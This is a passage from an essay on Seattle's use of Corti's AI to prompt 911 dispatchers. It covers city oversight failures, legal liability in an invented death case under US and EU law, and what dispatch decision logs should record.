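The department has a partial defence for the first few years. Lombard said that until the live prompts began, the department used Corti's AI only to check the quality of completed calls. At that stage, a biased result could lead to unfair feedback for a dispatcher, but it couldn't send a patient to the wrong service. That defence ended when the software began to influence live calls in December 2023. Before switching on the prompts, the department should have reopened the memo and either followed each recommendation or recorded why it would not.

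The department had made some of its work with Corti public. A 2021 press release on Business Wire announced that it was using the company's triage software to manage the protocols that call-takers follow. But few 911 callers would have read the release, and it appeared two years before the live prompts.

The city's chief technology officer also had reason to look into the matter. Since 2019 the officer has had to report to the City Council every year on whether the city's surveillance ordinance is meeting its goals, including for different communities, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025). The ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Beekman found that nobody had assessed Corti's AI under it. Yet the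 City Auditor's office had reviewed the fire department's ordinary computer-aided dispatch software, which recommends units based on the reported problem and location (Garcia and Jones, 2022, *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). It's hard to see why that software would need a review when software that analyses a caller's voice would not.

A more recent city policy makes the duty clearer. Employees must complete a racial equity assessment before using AI in a new way, and the chief technology officer is responsible for enforcing the rule, according to The Urbanist. The rule should help with future projects but may not cover a system that is already running. The mayor's office says it will develop a way to reassess AI that earlier administrations authorised, and has promised a public update in early 2027.

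The council and the mayor can hardly be blamed for ignoring a memo they may never have seen, but they have known about the prompts since the reporting in June 2026. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, questioned the department in September and wants the city to track the waits for ambulances that nurses order. Another member, Rob Saka, welcomed the fact that humans remained "in the loop", but that is reassuring only if the dispatchers can catch the errors.

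Mayor Katie Wilson had shown that she could pause a technology. Early in 2026 she halted the wider rollout of Microsoft's office chatbot to city staff, according to KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026). She also paused an expansion of police cameras for an outside audit, which cost about $233,000 and produced 19 recommendations. South Seattle Emerald's *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion* (2026) reports that she resumed the expansion in November and promised to implement most of the recommendations. The city pays Corti about $260,000 a year, so a similar audit of the prompts would cost less than one more year of the service.

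The fire department has shown that it can consult the public too. It proposed a fleet of up to three drones in July 2026. Duan (2026), in *Seattle Fire Department wants to start using drones. Here's why*, reports that the department consulted the civil liberties group ACLU of Washington and the city's civil rights office, held a public meeting and invited comments. The council and the mayor must also approve the drones. The department estimates that it would have used them on about 1% of calls in 2025, whereas Corti's software listens to every medical call.

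Internal warnings are easy to lose when nobody has to respond to them. In an earlier Seattle dispute, a former manager of the 911 centre said he had warned the city about address flags based on incomplete or outdated information, which can delay medical help (*Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem*, The Columbian). A city could require a named official to answer every such warning in writing, and could block live use until that official has signed off the precautions. The technology officer's memo would then have stopped the launch automatically, unless someone had signed a decision to go ahead.

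### Who the family could sue

The family of the man in the invented case may also want compensation. In the United States, their first obstacle would probably be immunity. The rules vary, but many states protect public emergency services and their staff from claims over ordinary carelessness. Common exceptions are gross negligence, which is an extreme lack of care, and wilful, wanton or reckless conduct, which roughly means causing harm on purpose or ignoring a serious and obvious risk.

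The dispatcher's nine-second approval would probably count as ordinary carelessness at most. A director who had read about the model's weakness and launched it anyway would be easier to sue. This is a poor incentive, because the director in the invented case is safer for not having read the appendix. A court could avoid rewarding her ignorance by asking what a competent buyer would have found out. The exceptions presumably explain why the Cincinnati lawsuit, whose defendants range from a call-taker to the city manager, alleges "wanton and/or reckless" misconduct, as WVXU reported.

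Courts in some states also hold that a duty owed to the general public can't support a claim by one person. An exception may apply if the centre made a specific promise and the caller relied on it. If the call-taker had told the daughter that an ambulance was coming and not to drive her father to hospital, the family's case would be stronger.

A private contractor may have less protection than a public service. Hogan's estate sued both Seattle and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial, but it leaves no court ruling on who was responsible. Public authorities elsewhere also have special protection, as the owner of Wivenhoe Dam did in its successful appeal.

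The family could sue the copilot's developer instead, for negligence or for selling a defective product. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product for this purpose, and some states extend part of their emergency services' immunity to companies that supply 911 systems. The developer would also argue that the dispatcher made the decision, and could cite its marketing claim that the software only supports human judgement. Even if the family won, the contract might require the ambulance service to reimburse the developer, so a buyer should check for this before signing.

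The law will soon be clearer in the European Union. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The family would not have to show that the developer was careless. They would have to prove three things:

1. The copilot was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people were entitled to expect.
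2. They suffered damage that the directive covers, such as a death.
3. The defect caused the damage.

Proving a defect would be difficult, because nobody can expect software to be right about every patient, so a wrong ranking isn't necessarily a defect. A better argument would be that people are entitled to expect a dispatch copilot to cope with the words callers use, or at least to indicate when it can't. The developer's own tests would be the best evidence. Once the family has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family has shown that it is likely.

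The dispatcher's approval would not reduce the developer's liability to the family, because under the directive a manufacturer can't pay less just because someone else also contributed to the harm. The developer could still try to recover some of the money from the ambulance service under national law. It might also argue that the service's threshold, rather than a defect in the product, caused the death. A copilot in use before the cut-off date will generally remain subject to the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

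The revised directive mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it wouldn't help the family sue the ambulance service for setting the threshold badly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, including fault by an organisation that uses AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A family suing the service must therefore rely on national law, and will often have to prove that a longer trial or a lower threshold would have changed the ranking or triggered an alert.

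### What a decision log must contain

Neither an inquiry nor a court can apportion responsibility unless it can reconstruct what happened. An ordinary dispatch log would show that the dispatcher assigned the ambulance to the woman at 2:10, which makes the death look like her mistake alone. A log that told the full story would contain:

- **The advice.** This means both patients' scores, 63 and 60, as well as the name at the top of the list. A three-point gap was a reason to look more closely.
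- **The information behind it.** The daughter's words should be in the log with the time when the call-taker entered them.
- **The model version and settings.** These include the threshold of 20, the date it changed and the name of the person who changed it.
- **Alerts that did not appear.** The man's score rose by 14 points, which would have triggered an alert under the old setting.
- **What was on the screen.** The daughter's words were in a closed record, so the dispatcher would not have seen them.
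- **The time taken.** Nine seconds looks careless until the log also shows that she was on the radio.
- **The officer's decision.** If she overrode the advice, the log should give her reason, and it should also include any instruction she received.
- **The outcome.** The ambulance crew's findings would show whether the ranking was right.

A version number is useful only if someone keeps that version of the model. Corti's 2019 agreement with Seattle described an application that "trains itself by listening to actual calls" and keeps improving. The 2026 version of such software might not reproduce a prompt it gave in 2023. The log should therefore record the exact output the officer saw, and the contract should require the supplier to keep old versions for investigators.

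The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Hogan's estate settled its case about four years after her long wait. Keeping every log for several years would be safer than deleting logs after six months unless the patient died or was seriously harmed, because a centre might not learn of some deaths in time, particularly if a contractor handles the patients. But longer storage increases the risk to privacy, since the logs contain medical details and recordings of people in distress.

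Supervisors' instructions can easily be left out of a log. In San Francisco, a new dispatcher asked a supervisor how to handle a child's call about an unconscious mother. The supervisor allegedly said to send a street crisis team without medics, and about seven minutes passed before anyone realised that a medic was needed, according to Gazetteer SF's *Dial D for dysfunction*. A log that named only the dispatcher would attribute the error to the wrong person.

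Managers can also make a log less useful by not recording what they learn from it. In Cincinnati, lawyers used the time stamps to reconstruct events to the second, but in their suit they also allege an unwritten policy of not documenting the centre's failures.

### Whether override logs will be used against officers

Officers may worry that a detailed log will make them easier to blame. An override record names the officer, shows that she rejected the advice and preserves the reason she typed in a hurry. If the patient later dies, the record can look like an admission of fault. Such worries don't depend on AI. The San Francisco dispatchers who described their centre's problems asked for anonymity because they feared professional repercussions.

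Seattle Red, a commentary site, reports that after a Seattle police officer faced a second complaint, many fellow officers suspected the city of using AI to search old records for policy violations. The city denies doing so and calls the timing a coincidence. Whether or not the officers were right, staff who believe that managers search their records for mistakes will be less willing to write down honest reasons.

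Corti's AI prompts Seattle's dispatchers during live calls and also helps check the quality of completed ones. Corti describes the checks as a way to change behaviour. Using AI for them makes sense, because reviewing one call by hand could take 30 to 40 minutes and staff can review only a few. But a dispatcher might reasonably wonder whether ignoring a prompt will count against her later. Lombard's assurance that there is no penalty would be more convincing if the department published what the checks measure.

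Keeping no log would leave officers worse off in some cases. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, warned that if nobody keeps the AI's draft of a police report, an officer who certifies the report can't prove that the software introduced an error in it. She then can't establish that hers was an error "of oversight, and not falsehood", as the prosecutors put it in a letter quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*. Similarly, without a record of her screen, the dispatcher in the invented case can't prove that the daughter's words were hidden from her.

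How fairly a dispatcher is judged depends partly on which records managers read. Suppose she overrides the copilot 50 times in a year, improving the outcome 35 times and making it worse 15 times. If managers open her log only after a complaint or a death, they will see some of the 15 and almost none of the 35. She will look reckless, although her judgement was better than the copilot's in most of the 50 cases. A random sample would be fairer, particularly if it included cases where she followed the copilot's advice.

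Having to justify every override but no approvals would also push her towards following the copilot. A centre could instead ask her to explain a small random sample of both, and let her do so after the call. Choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "new information from caller" or "crew closer than shown", would take a few seconds and make the answers easier to analyse.

Centres can't promise staff that nobody outside the review team will ever see the logs, because a court may order disclosure and public records laws may apply. But they can agree with staff in writing, before launch, that override rates will play no part in appraisals and that discipline will require evidence of recklessness or dishonesty. They could also give an officer under investigation the complete log, including the threshold, the hidden alert and the supervisor's instructions, before anyone interviews her about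 the nine seconds.
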